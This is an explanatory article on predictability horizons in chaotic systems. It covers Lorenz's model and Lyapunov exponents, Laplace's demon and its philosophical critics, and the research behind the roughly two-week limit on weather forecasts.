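# Predictability horizons in chaotic systems as a limit on any forecaster

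## What is a predictability horizon, and how is it calculated?

The predictability horizon is the lead time at which a forecast's error passes a stated tolerance. No forecaster knows the present state of anything exactly, and in some systems a slight error about the present soon becomes a large error about the future. Astronomers and meteorologists both work from well-tested physical laws, but astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while meteorologists lose track of an individual storm within a couple of weeks, in large part because small errors grow much faster in the atmosphere. A horizon means little unless the forecaster states both the tolerance and the quantity being forecast. Rain in one street and average pressure over a continent, for example, have different horizons even in the same atmosphere.

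### Lorenz's two runs

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the problem by accident while running a simplified 12-variable model of the atmosphere on an early computer at MIT. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. Lorenz wanted a closer look at one stretch of simulated weather, so he stopped the machine and typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months, and the new numbers were nothing like the old ones. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, but the cause was rounding, since the printout gave only three decimal places. According to the American Physical Society, one number was .506127 in the computer's memory but .506 on paper.

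The gap between Lorenz's two runs doubled roughly every four days. At that rate, an error of 0.000127 takes about 13 doublings, or 52 days, to reach a size of 1, which is consistent with Lorenz's observation that the last resemblance disappeared "somewhere in the second month".

He then went looking for the simplest equations that behave this way. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, took a layer of fluid heated from below and reduced its motion to three variables:

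dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the convection, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The constants are σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, where r measures how strongly heating drives the fluid. Above r = 24.74, steady convection becomes unstable. The solution then circles one of two steady states in widening loops, crosses over to circle the other, and keeps switching at irregular intervals, even though the equations contain no randomness.

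*On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation* (Liao and Wang, 2013) compares two runs of the Lorenz system whose starting points differed only in the twentieth decimal place of Z. Both runs carried enough digits to make rounding error negligible. They agreed until about time 51, then quickly separated.

Lorenz also had a general reason to expect such behaviour. A system whose motion stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has already visited. If neighbouring states always stayed close together, the system would from then on roughly retrace its old path, and so would be periodic or nearly so. A bounded system that has settled down will therefore repeat itself, at least approximately, unless neighbouring states move apart.

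### What counts as chaos

Chaos is deterministic, bounded motion in which nearby starting states separate exponentially on average. Deterministic means that only one outcome can follow from a given state, whereas a random system allows several. Two runs of Lorenz's equations from identical numbers on the same machine therefore give identical paths, but a forecaster never knows the exact starting values of the system being forecast.

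Chaotic systems differ from merely unstable ones because their motion is bounded. Two savings accounts with the same interest rate and slightly different opening balances also drift apart exponentially, but they are easy to forecast because the balances grow as fast as the gap, so a 1 per cent error remains a 1 per cent error. In a chaotic system, the errors grow while the range of possible states does not. Motter and Campbell compare the process to kneading dough. The motion stretches any small blob of starting states into a filament, which repeatedly folds back on itself because it is confined to a limited range.

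A system's attractor is the set of states on which its long-run motion stays. For a pendulum that friction brings to rest, the attractor is a single point, with dimension zero; for a steady oscillation, it is a closed loop, with dimension one. Lorenz calculated that in his system any small volume of starting states shrinks to 0.00007 of its size in one typical loop, so the motion ends up on something as thin as a surface. This apparent surface is actually an infinite stack of surfaces lying extremely close together. The attractor's dimension is about 2.06, which Motter and Campbell interpret as the effective number of degrees of freedom left once the system has settled on it.

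Errors cannot grow forever because the attractor has a finite size. They level off at saturation, when two forecasts differ as much as two states picked at random from the system's history. At that point, a forecast's average squared error is twice that of always predicting the long-run mean.

### The formula

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which very small errors grow. If δ is the initial error, meaning the difference between the true starting state and the one the forecaster assumes, and E(t) is the error at time t, then

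λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ→0) (1/t) ln(E(t)/δ)

The limit of zero error must be taken before the limit of infinite time, or saturation would distort the measurement. A system with n variables has n Lyapunov exponents, which are the rates at which the axes grow or shrink as a tiny ball of possible starting states becomes an ellipsoid. The fastest-growing axis soon dominates, so "the" Lyapunov exponent usually means the largest.

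For Lorenz's system, Sprott's *Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* (2005) gives exponents of 0.906, 0 and −14.572. The positive exponent is the average rate at which nearby states separate. The zero exponent applies to states that follow each other along the same path, whose separation neither grows nor shrinks on average. The negative exponent is the rate at which states collapse onto the attractor. The three add up to −13.67, which matches the rate of volume contraction that Lorenz derived directly from the equations (σ + b + 1, or 41/3). The exponents also give the attractor's dimension, 2 + 0.906/14.572 = 2.062.

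The horizon now takes two lines. While errors are small, E(t) = δe^(λt). Setting this equal to the tolerance Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

which is the standard estimate in the review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, *Predictability*. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, about 1.1 time units in Lorenz's system. Errors there double every 0.77 units, or roughly once per loop. With a tolerance of 1, on variables that range over some 40 units, the formula gives these horizons:

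| Initial error δ | Horizon T (time units) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 30.5 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 50.9 |

The last row is the case that Liao and Wang ran, and their computers gave 51.

Each tenfold cut in the initial error adds (ln 10)/λ to the horizon, about 2.5 time units, whether it is the first such cut or the twentieth. The horizon therefore grows only logarithmically with precision. Extending it from 15 to 30 time units requires measurements a million times more precise, and doubling it again, to 61, requires a further trillionfold improvement. Tolerating a larger forecast error helps just as little, because the tolerance is inside the same logarithm. A smaller λ would help much more, but λ is a property of the system, and the forecaster's skill cannot change it.

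Researchers have tested this rule in long simulations, treating rounding error as the initial error. In *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, Kehlet and Logg (2013) found that errors grow on average as 10^(0.388T), where T is time, so each extra digit of arithmetic again extends the horizon by about 2.5 time units. The usual computer precision of 16 digits keeps the solution accurate until about time 40. With 420 digits, they reached time 1,000, by which point the system had multiplied any error in the starting values by roughly 10^388.

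Liao and Wang reached time 10,000 using 4,180 digits, 1,200 processors and nine days of computing. By an estimate they cite, a standard method (fourth-order Runge–Kutta) would have needed some 10^160 years of processor time to reach even time 1,000. Their better algorithm made the computation feasible, but the starting values still had to be right to about 4,000 decimal places.

### The horizon as a budget of information

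A simple chaotic system shows why the logarithm in the formula can be read as a count of bits. The system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops any whole part. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. A forecaster who knows the first 30 binary digits of the starting number therefore knows 29 digits of the next number, and none after 30 steps. The Lyapunov exponent of this map is ln 2, which corresponds to a loss of one bit per step.

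In a system with one positive Lyapunov exponent λ, a forecaster loses λ/ln 2 bits of information about the state per unit of time, or 1.3 bits in the Lorenz system. If the initial error is one millionth of the tolerance, the forecaster starts with about 20 bits of useful information, which last 15.3 time units, as in the table.

Boffetta and colleagues illustrate the same rate with a message to Mars. Suppose someone on Earth wants a friend there to follow a chaotic sequence to within a tolerance Δ. The friend has the equations, so the sender only needs to transmit the current state with precision δ, and an update whenever the error reaches Δ. Each message takes log₂(Δ/δ) bits and lasts for a time (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). The average rate is therefore λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time, whether the messages are precise and infrequent or rough and frequent. Tracking a chaotic system requires at least this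 rate, even with perfect equations.

When a system has several positive Lyapunov exponents, the right measure of how fast a forecaster loses information about its state is the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. To define it, we divide the space of possible states into small cells and record a history as the list of cells the system passes through. In a chaotic system, the number of histories with any real chance of occurring grows exponentially with time, and the entropy is the rate of that growth in the limit of ever finer cells. In general, the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents is an upper bound on the entropy, but in the typical case the two are equal, a result known as Pesin's identity. The negative exponents drop out because a forecaster with limited resolution cannot see states converging inside a single cell. The entropy is zero for regular motion such as a periodic orbit, positive but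 finite for chaos, and infinite for truly random motion over a continuous range of states.

### Where the formula fails

Boffetta and colleagues call the formula too naive for any realistic system. One good reason is that λ is an average over the whole attractor. Kehlet and Logg found that errors in Lorenz's system grow very fast at some moments and shrink at others. Assuming the fastest growth rate throughout would put the horizon of a 16-digit computation at 1.1 time units, but the true figure is about 40. Some starting states therefore allow longer forecasts than others, and a single horizon for a system is a typical value.

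A deeper problem is that λ describes infinitesimal errors, whereas real errors and tolerances are finite. Consider two planets and a small asteroid with a chaotic orbit. The asteroid pulls slightly on the planets, so all three bodies strictly form one chaotic system with one largest exponent. The formula therefore wrongly gives the planets the asteroid's short horizon, no matter how light the asteroid is. Boffetta and colleagues built a toy model in which a chaotic variable acts on a regular one with a strength of 10⁻⁵. The error in the chaotic variable soon saturates. After that, it affects the regular variable only as faint noise, and the error there grows as the square root of time. For a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of about 1, the formula gives a horizon of 33 steps, but the regular variable stays predictable for on the order of ten billion steps.

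The atmosphere's largest Lyapunov exponent reflects small, fast convective motions, yet forecasters can predict the large-scale weather about ten days ahead.

To deal with such cases Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent. The recipe is to run many pairs of forecasts, time how long an error of size s takes to double, and average the result to get ⟨τ(s)⟩. The growth rate at that size is λ(s) = ln 2/⟨τ(s)⟩, and the horizon is the total time spent passing through all the sizes between δ and Δ:

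T = ∫ ds/(s·λ(s)), from s = δ to s = Δ

If λ(s) is constant, the integral reduces to the simple formula. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains when this is the case. In a system with one characteristic scale, like Lorenz's, λ(s) stays flat until the error nears the size of the attractor and then drops to zero, so the simple formula holds almost until saturation. In a turbulent fluid, λ(s) is flat only for errors smaller than the velocities of the smallest eddies. Above that it falls as 1/s², so in this range an error ten times smaller has a relative growth rate a hundred times higher.

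The horizon is then proportional to Δ² − δ², where Δ is the tolerance and δ is the initial error. If the initial error is a tenth of the tolerance, the horizon is 99 per cent of the longest that this growth law allows, so eliminating the error would add only the remaining 1 per cent. This limit, which holds however small the initial error, is the butterfly effect in its strict, multi-scale sense. It is the basis of the usual argument for a two-week limit on weather forecasts.

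### How forecasters find and score a horizon

Weather services cannot measure the complete state of the atmosphere directly, so they estimate it by data assimilation, which combines the latest observations with a short forecast from a few hours before. They give more weight to whichever they expect to be more accurate at each place. The resulting estimate is called the analysis, and its distance from the truth is the initial error. A model then carries the analysis forward in time. Any difference between the model's rules and the real dynamics is model error, which introduces further error at every step. Running a single assimilation system over decades of old observations produces a reanalysis, a consistent reconstruction of past weather.

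Because errors grow faster on some days than on others, weather services also run an ensemble forecast, a set of many forecasts with slightly different starting states or slightly different models. Rain on Thursday is likely if most of the forecasts show it. When the forecasts diverge early, the horizon that week is short.

Forecasters usually score predictions of large-scale patterns by anomaly correlation. They subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast and observed maps and correlate what remains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and 0.6 is the customary threshold for useful skill, so a claim that forecasts "reach ten days" commonly means the score falls to 0.6 on day ten. This threshold is a chosen tolerance, and a stricter one would give a shorter horizon.

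A horizon calculated this way is a practical limit, which depends on current observations and models. The intrinsic limit is the horizon that would remain with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data. The simple formula contains no intrinsic limit, because a small enough δ makes T arbitrarily long. An intrinsic limit can exist only if errors grow faster at smaller scales, as they do in turbulence, or if physics prevents δ from shrinking below some minimum.

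Forecasters cannot measure an intrinsic limit directly because they have no perfect model. Researchers still use the alternative Lorenz proposed, now called an identical-twin experiment, in which they run one model twice from almost the same state and track how the two runs diverge. This treats the model as perfect, so the runs differ only because of the initial error, but the result is only as accurate as the model's simulation of real error growth. Lorenz could not calculate the limit for the real atmosphere from his three equations. As far as he could tell in 1963, it might have been a few days or a few centuries.

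## How did chaos change the idea of a perfect predictor?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined a forecaster with no predictability horizon. This intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, knows every force at work in nature at one instant and the situation of every object, down to the lightest atom. In Newton's mechanics, that means the position and velocity of every particle. It can also calculate from these data the state of the universe at any other time. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intelligence, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past.

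Laplace introduced the demon at the start of a book on probability to explain why people, unlike the demon, need probability. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two seem different. Astronomy showed how much that ignorance could be reduced. People had dreaded comets as signs of divine anger until Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and announced its next return for late 1758 or early 1759. Even so, Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon and would have to reason from partial knowledge. To find the probability of an event, he listed the cases we have no reason to choose between and took the fraction in which the event occurs.

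The thought experiment combines determinism, the idea that a system allows only one future, with predictability, the idea that some forecaster can work out that future. The physicist Jean Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, separates the two with the example of a clock in a locked drawer. Nobody outside can tell where its hands are, but its mechanism is still deterministic.

### From Maxwell to Lighthill

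Laplace left open how much a small gap in knowledge would affect a prediction. In *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell answered that the effect depends on whether the system is stable. An infinitely small change in the present makes only an infinitely small change in the future of a stable system, but it can make a finite difference to an unstable one in a finite time. Approximate knowledge of the present is then not enough to predict the future. His examples of instability include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and the spark that starts a forest fire. He also noted, crediting the physicist Balfour Stewart, that determinists took their examples from stable systems.

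Maxwell's definition of instability, taken literally, is stricter than chaos. The multi-scale butterfly effect meets it, but Lorenz's three equations do not, because a small enough error in them stays small up to any chosen date. In a chaotic system almost every state on the attractor is unstable, whereas Maxwell thought that unstable points were isolated and took up no appreciable part of the course of events.

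The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave a rigorous example in 1898. He studied a point that slides freely over a surface curved everywhere like a saddle, and showed that an arbitrarily small change in its starting direction can turn a path that stays nearby forever into one that runs off to infinity. In 1906 the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained what this meant for science. Measurement can only narrow the starting direction to a range, and that range includes directions that lead to both kinds of path. Duhem concluded that the exact mathematical solution is useless to a physicist, however good the instruments become.

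In *Chance*, Poincaré (1908) kept the idea of the demon and explained how chance can exist in a world that the demon could foresee. He wrote that we could never play a game of chance with such a being, because we would always lose. But we know the initial state only approximately, and a difference of a tenth of a degree in one place can determine which district a cyclone devastates. He also calculated how errors grow in a gas. If one collision multiplies a small deviation in a molecule's path by A, then n collisions multiply it by Aⁿ. The horizon formula is based on this exponential growth.

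In Poincaré's asteroid example, an error of a thousandth of a second of arc in an asteroid's mean daily motion puts its predicted position off by one second of arc after three years, a degree after ten thousand years and a full circle after three or four million. The error grows in proportion to time, so a measurement ten times better gives a forecast ten times longer. In the gas, if A is 10, the same improvement extends the forecast by only one collision.

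He also saw that chance must be more than ignorance. A life insurer pays reliable dividends without knowing when any client will die, and a doctor who revealed the dates would not change the dividends. He explained this with the example of a needle spinning over a dial of 100 alternating red and black sections. Changing the push by about one part in a thousand moves the result from red to black. This sensitivity makes a single spin unpredictable, but it also means that any smooth spread of pushes gives the two colours nearly equal chances, whatever the exact shape of the spread.

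Physicists still presented mechanics to the public as a science of prediction. In 1986 the applied mathematician James Lighthill, lecturing to the Royal Society for the tercentenary of Newton's *Principia*, apologised on behalf of his profession: "We collectively wish to apologize for having misled the general educated public". He was admitting that their confidence in prediction had been wrong even for systems that obey Newton's laws exactly. But as Bricmont points out, Lighthill began the passage with false generalisations about predictability and ended it by apologising for ideas about determinism. Chaos had discredited only the generalisations about predictability.

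### Does chaos refute the demon?

Chaos did not refute Laplace, and the common claim that it did rests on the same mistake. Motter and Campbell introduce their history by saying that Lorenz "revealed deterministic predictability to be an illusion", though they add that determinism and chaos are compatible. Laplace's demon has exact data, and an initial error of zero remains zero however fast errors grow. Chaos isn't evidence against determinism either, since mathematicians discover sensitivity to initial conditions by studying deterministic equations.

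Bricmont argues that chaos supports Laplace. If every classical system had to end up repeating itself, physicists might have concluded that deterministic laws could not account for the many parts of nature that look irregular. Chaos shows that they can. This removes an objection to determinism but does not show that nature is deterministic. For Bricmont, that question depends on the fundamental laws, which means quantum mechanics.

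Even an intelligence with perfect equations can't predict a chaotic system indefinitely if there is any error in its knowledge of the starting state. In Lorenz's system, an intelligence that knew the state to a million decimal places would still lose track of it after about 2.5 million time units. With enough digits it could predict the state at any given date, but no finite number would let it predict forever, so it differs from an ordinary forecaster only in how far ahead it can predict. Where the strict butterfly effect holds, there is a date beyond which no finite number of digits is enough.

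### What is new about chaotic unpredictability

Unstable systems were familiar long before chaos theory. In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2009), the philosopher Charlotte Werndl asked how chaotic systems are unpredictable in a way that other deterministic systems are not, and rejected the usual answers. The most popular is exponential error growth, but this also occurs in systems that are merely unstable, like the savings accounts of the previous section. She also rejected the answer that adds a requirement of bounded motion, because some systems that mathematicians class as chaotic are unbounded, and even in bounded ones errors need not grow rapidly over any particular stretch of time.

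Werndl also rejects the answer that forecasts of chaotic systems eventually fail however small the initial error, because forecasts of many regular systems fail in the same way. The philosopher Peter Smith had proposed that chaos is special because it combines large-scale order, in the form of an attractor, with small-scale disorder. Werndl replies that many chaotic systems, including all those without friction or other dissipation, have no attractor.

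Her own answer uses a property named mixing, which she proposes as the definition of chaos. Let A be what the forecaster knows about the past, B the event to be predicted, and ε a difference in probability too small to matter. A is practically irrelevant to B when

|p(B given A) − p(B)| < ε

In a mixing system this holds for every A, B and ε, provided that A lies far enough in the past. In the number-doubling system of the previous section, once the digits a forecaster knows have run out, the chance that the number is below one half is 1/2, the same as for someone who never saw them. Ideal asteroids on regular orbits differ because an old measurement of an asteroid's mean daily motion remains informative about that motion forever, even though the asteroid's position becomes uncertain.

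Werndl's definition requires A to have a probability above zero, which is true of any measurement with a margin of error. The demon knows the exact state, a single point whose probability in a continuous range of states is normally zero, so the result does not apply to exact knowledge of this kind. Mixing is of limited use to a working forecaster because it gives no rate. "Far enough in the past" could mean a second or a million years, and calculating a horizon still requires the speed at which errors grow.

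### Are there exact values to know?

The demon can escape the limits set by chaos only if an exact state exists. In *Physics without Determinism*, the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin (2019) doubt that it does. They argue that classical physics is deterministic only if every quantity has an actual value with infinitely many digits already fixed. Such a number typically contains infinite information, but the Bekenstein bound allows only a finite amount in a finite volume.

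They therefore propose "finite-information quantities". At any moment, only the first N binary digits of such a quantity are definite. Each later digit has a propensity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its tendency to become 1. Beyond some further digit, every propensity is 1/2. In the number-doubling system, the undecided digits move to the front one by one and become definite by chance, so two systems in identical states can have different futures. Even the demon would have a prediction horizon of roughly N steps.

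Gisin (2024) suggests in *Elegance, Facts, and Scientific Truths* that because physicists could calculate eclipses, they assumed the climate, which obeys the same equations, must be just as determined. He asks whether that conclusion came from facts or from a wish for elegant explanations.

Observation cannot settle whether classical physics is deterministic, because Del Santo and Gisin designed their indeterministic version to give the same predictions as the standard one. Limiting physical quantities to finite information does not by itself make the future open. They consider restricting physics to fractions, each of which contains only finite information, and concede that all the digits of a fraction are still fixed in advance. The open future comes from their separate assumption that later digits are not yet definite. The Bekenstein bound comes from physics beyond classical mechanics,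 so it cannot show that classical mechanics itself is indeterministic.

The proposal also has an internal difficulty, which they call the classical measurement problem. If chance settles the digits, something must determine when this happens and ensure that a second measurement finds the same digits as the first. A universal rate would not work, because one system may bring up a single new digit per step and another a thousand. A rate that depended on the measuring apparatus would seem to require new equations, which would make the proposal a rival theory instead of a reinterpretation. They revised the definition after a published criticism, and in their *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"* (2020) they acknowledged that fundamental questions remained open. The dispute makes no difference to a forecaster with real instruments, because a digit that nobody can measure shortens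 the forecast as much as one that does not exist.

### A predictor inside the world

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) raised a problem for a predictor that is part of the universe it predicts. The problem remains even if exact values exist and nothing is chaotic. Wolpert (2017) gave a simpler version of the argument in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*.

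Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A prediction device consists of two functions on U. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question it is asked, and Y(u) is its yes-or-no answer. The device can predict a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history where X(u) = x, the answer is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Every device has some quantity it cannot get right. In the proof, the device is asked whether its own answer will be "no". If it says "yes" it is wrong, and if it says "no" the correct answer was "yes". Wolpert turns this into a question about the physical future. He takes all the states of the universe at 11 o'clock in which Laplace is thinking "yes" and follows each one forward to noon. Before 11, Laplace is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside that set of noon states, and he cannot answer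 correctly. Building a second demon to answer the question does not help, because the theorem also applies to the two demons combined.

A second theorem says that two predictors, Alice and Bob, cannot both predict each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of the other's setup. If Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no, they cannot both be right, because Bob's answer would have to match Alice's and Alice's would have to be the opposite of Bob's. In any group of such independent predictors, at most one can predict all the others.

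These proofs do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. They hold in a finite universe, and even for a device that answers after the event. But they rule out very little, because each device fails on some question that another device may be able to answer. They do not show that a device must fail to predict next week's rain. Wolpert describes Laplace as wrong only "in a limited sense". The theorems do not apply to an intelligence outside the universe, and they are compatible with determinism, since the state at noon can be fully fixed even though Laplace cannot announce it correctly.

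A demon inside the universe would also need somewhere to store its data. Del Santo and Gisin quote the physicist Stephen Blundell, who concluded that the entire universe lacks the resources for a demon able to analyse even a fairly limited macroscopic system.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Wolpert's question to Laplace is difficult because giving an answer affects whether that answer is correct. Milder cases are common. For example, a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers another way, and a prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on it. Wolpert argues that some forecasts can allow for the effect of their own publication, because engineers already allow for such effects in adaptive control, where a controller keeps adjusting to the system it influences.

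Suppose the delay on a bridge would be 30 minutes without a forecast, and announcing a delay of D minutes reduces it to 30 − D/2 minutes because some drivers stay away. A forecaster who announces 30 will see a delay of 15, but one who announces 20 will be right. Such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the announcement and the outcome share a fixed range and the outcome varies continuously with the announcement. As the announced figure rises from the bottom of the range to the top, it must equal the outcome at some point.

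The method can fail when the response to a forecast jumps. If someone always does the opposite of what the forecaster announces, no yes-or-no announcement will come true, though the forecaster may still be able to write down the right answer and keep it secret. In a chaotic system, however, secrecy does not remove the forecaster's influence. The computer that produces a weather forecast gives off heat, and unless the forecast accounts for it, the heat's effect on the air will grow like any other error.

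## Why is the limit for weather put at about two weeks?

The two-week figure comes from a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The panel was considering a plan to observe the whole atmosphere at once, and needed to know how far better observations could extend forecasts. It used three recently built, realistic computer models of the global circulation for identical-twin experiments. In its report, the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966), the panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

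*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the experiments produced different limits. In one set of runs, forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere lost all value after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on whether the initial error was random, wave-like or local. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, the flow was nearly periodic for the first 30 days, and errors grew slowly. The flow then became more irregular, and errors doubled every six or seven days. The panel thought the slow phase was unlike the real atmosphere, where strong instabilities always seem to be present. It relied most on Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa's model at UCLA, in which errors doubled about every five days. Warren Washington, who plotted the errors from an early run, recalls in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that they seemed to peak at about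 three weeks.

The panel extrapolated its two-week limit from the five-day doubling time. At that rate, an error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks and grows about sevenfold, so the limit applies to a forecast whose initial error is a seventh of the saturation level. As Lorenz (1975) noted, theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not give the rate, and the first ideas about the rate came from very simple models. Better models gave shorter doubling times, and estimates have settled at 1.2 to 1.7 days, according to *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018). Even with a doubling time of 1.7 days, an initial error of a seventh of the saturation level would saturate in less than five days. Modern estimates of the limit are also about two weeks, but they start from far smaller errors, so they do not confirm the 1966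 calculation.

### Lorenz's argument from many scales

The 1966 reasoning, like the simple horizon formula, implied no intrinsic limit, since each halving of the initial error would add another five days to the forecast. Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that this does not hold for the real atmosphere, because its small motions lose predictability much faster than its large ones.

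Lorenz divided the atmosphere's motions into 21 size bands. Each band covered eddies (swirls of air) half as large as those in the band above, from the circumference of the Earth down to about 38 metres. He wrote one equation for the error in each band and set the strength of the links between bands from an estimate of the atmosphere's kinetic energy at each size. He then put a small error into the smallest eddies and noted when the error in each larger band saturated. Motions the size of a cumulus cloud became unpredictable after about an hour, weather systems after a few days and the largest motions after a few weeks. The gaps between successive saturation times shrank regularly towards the smaller bands, and from this pattern he estimated that including still smaller eddies would add almost nothing to these times.

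A shorter version of the argument, which ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) sets out, needs only the time an eddy takes to turn over. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.) Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and let E(k) be the kinetic energy per unit of wavenumber. Eddies of size 1/k have an energy of about kE(k), so their speed is about the square root of that. Dividing size by speed gives the turnover time:

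τ(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

Suppose that an error needs about one turnover time to saturate eddies of one size and spread to eddies twice as large. The time it takes to climb from the smallest eddies to the largest is then the sum of the turnover times at every doubling of size. If the energy falls off as E(k) ∝ k^(−p), then

τ(k) ∝ k^((p−3)/2)

and the value of p decides whether the sum is finite. Meteorologists call −p the slope of the spectrum, because a power law is a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

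For a slope of −5/3, which is typical of three-dimensional turbulence, τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If τ₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, the total is

T = τ₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ₀/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ₀

An infinite number of steps therefore takes a finite time. If the largest eddies turn over in one day, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches and saturates the largest ones in 2.7 days. For a slope of −3, the exponent is zero and every step takes the same time, so the sum τ₀(1 + 1 + 1 + …) grows without limit.

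| Size of the eddies in which the error starts, relative to the largest | Total time with a −5/3 slope (in units of τ₀) | Total time with a −3 slope (in units of τ₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.28 | 4 |
| 1/64 | 2.60 | 7 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69 | 11 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 2.70 | 21 |

The last row spans the same range of sizes as Lorenz's 21 bands. On a −5/3 slope, a forecaster who knows every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size can extend the forecast by less than 1 per cent by learning all the smaller ones. On a −3 slope, each halving of the smallest known size adds a fixed amount of time, as each extra digit of precision does in Lorenz's three-variable system.

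Measurements from commercial aircraft show both slopes in the real atmosphere, near −3 for weather systems thousands of kilometres across and near −5/3 for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres. Lorenz's main results assumed −5/3 even for the large systems. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) describes this as the primary objection to his model, because he combined the −5/3 slope with an equation for two-dimensional flow, for which theory and observation both favour −3 at those scales.

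The mixed spectrum still gives a finite limit, because an error grows through the −5/3 range in a finite time, and its scale then doubles only a few times in the larger-scale −3 range before reaching the size of the planet. But in a doctoral thesis using simplified turbulence models, Leung found that the −3 range strongly damps error growth in the neighbouring part of the −5/3 range. The fast growth may therefore appear only in global models that resolve motions of a few kilometres, and few models could do so until recently.

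### How an error spreads from a cloud to a continent

Lorenz's sum leaves out clouds and storms. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz distinguish three stages in how a very small error grows in the atmosphere, each with its own physical cause.

Forecast errors first grow through convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. A slight difference in temperature or humidity can change whether and where a thundercloud forms. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses, so a forecast that puts a cloud in the wrong place also puts heat there.

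As the surrounding air adjusts to this heat, rising air spreads out near the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and sets off gravity waves, in which air bobs up and down around its natural level. Errors in the divergent wind, the part of the wind that flows out from a point or in towards it, then shift air in and around the jet stream. This leaves an error in the rotational wind, the swirling flow around high- and low-pressure systems.

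From then on, the error grows with the large-scale weather. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air through a process called baroclinic instability, which also amplifies any difference between two forecasts. The forecasts differ first in the strength and position of a storm, and later in whether there is a storm at all.

Judt mapped most of this sequence in a global simulation. In the first 12 hours, the error grew along the tropical rain belt and along weather fronts. Over the next day and a half it spread beyond the storms, and by day five it had reached the entire troposphere. The global error energy grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in an initial burst. Its doubling time started below one hour and lengthened steadily over two days. From day three to day ten, the error energy doubled about every 39 hours.

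Lorenz's theory predicts the slowing growth for a −5/3 spectrum, and the nearly constant rate that followed matches a −3 spectrum. But the error grew at all scales at once, rather than filling the small scales and then moving on to larger ones in turn, as Lorenz had described. The turnover-time sum is therefore a good guide to why the limit is finite, but it doesn't accurately describe how the error spreads across scales.

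### The identical-twin experiments

In the decade or so before Judt's study, faster computers let meteorologists run global models detailed enough to include the early, fast stage of error growth. Judt's model had a grid spacing of 4 km and nearly 37 million cells in each layer. He ran one 21-day simulation of October and November 2012 and treated it as the truth. He restarted it from three different dates, each time adding random noise of about 0.01 °C to the temperatures, far less than any observing system could detect. Only the longest restart, which ran for 20 days, reached saturation, on day 17. Because this result comes from a single pair of runs, Judt prefers to put the limit at two to three weeks.

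He also compared two hypothetical forecasters, one who knows every scale of motion almost perfectly and one who knows only the large weather systems. He estimated that the first could forecast at most two days farther ahead, because small-scale errors grow so fast.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, measured how far present forecasts are from the limit. They ran ten-member ensembles of ECMWF's 9 km operational model from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. One set of ensembles began with errors as large as the real uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses, and the other with errors a tenth as large. The errors saturated after 10 to 12 days in the first set and after 14 to 15 in the second. The anomaly correlation, a measure of forecast skill, fell to 0.6 at about day 10 in the first set and between days 13 and 15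 in the second.

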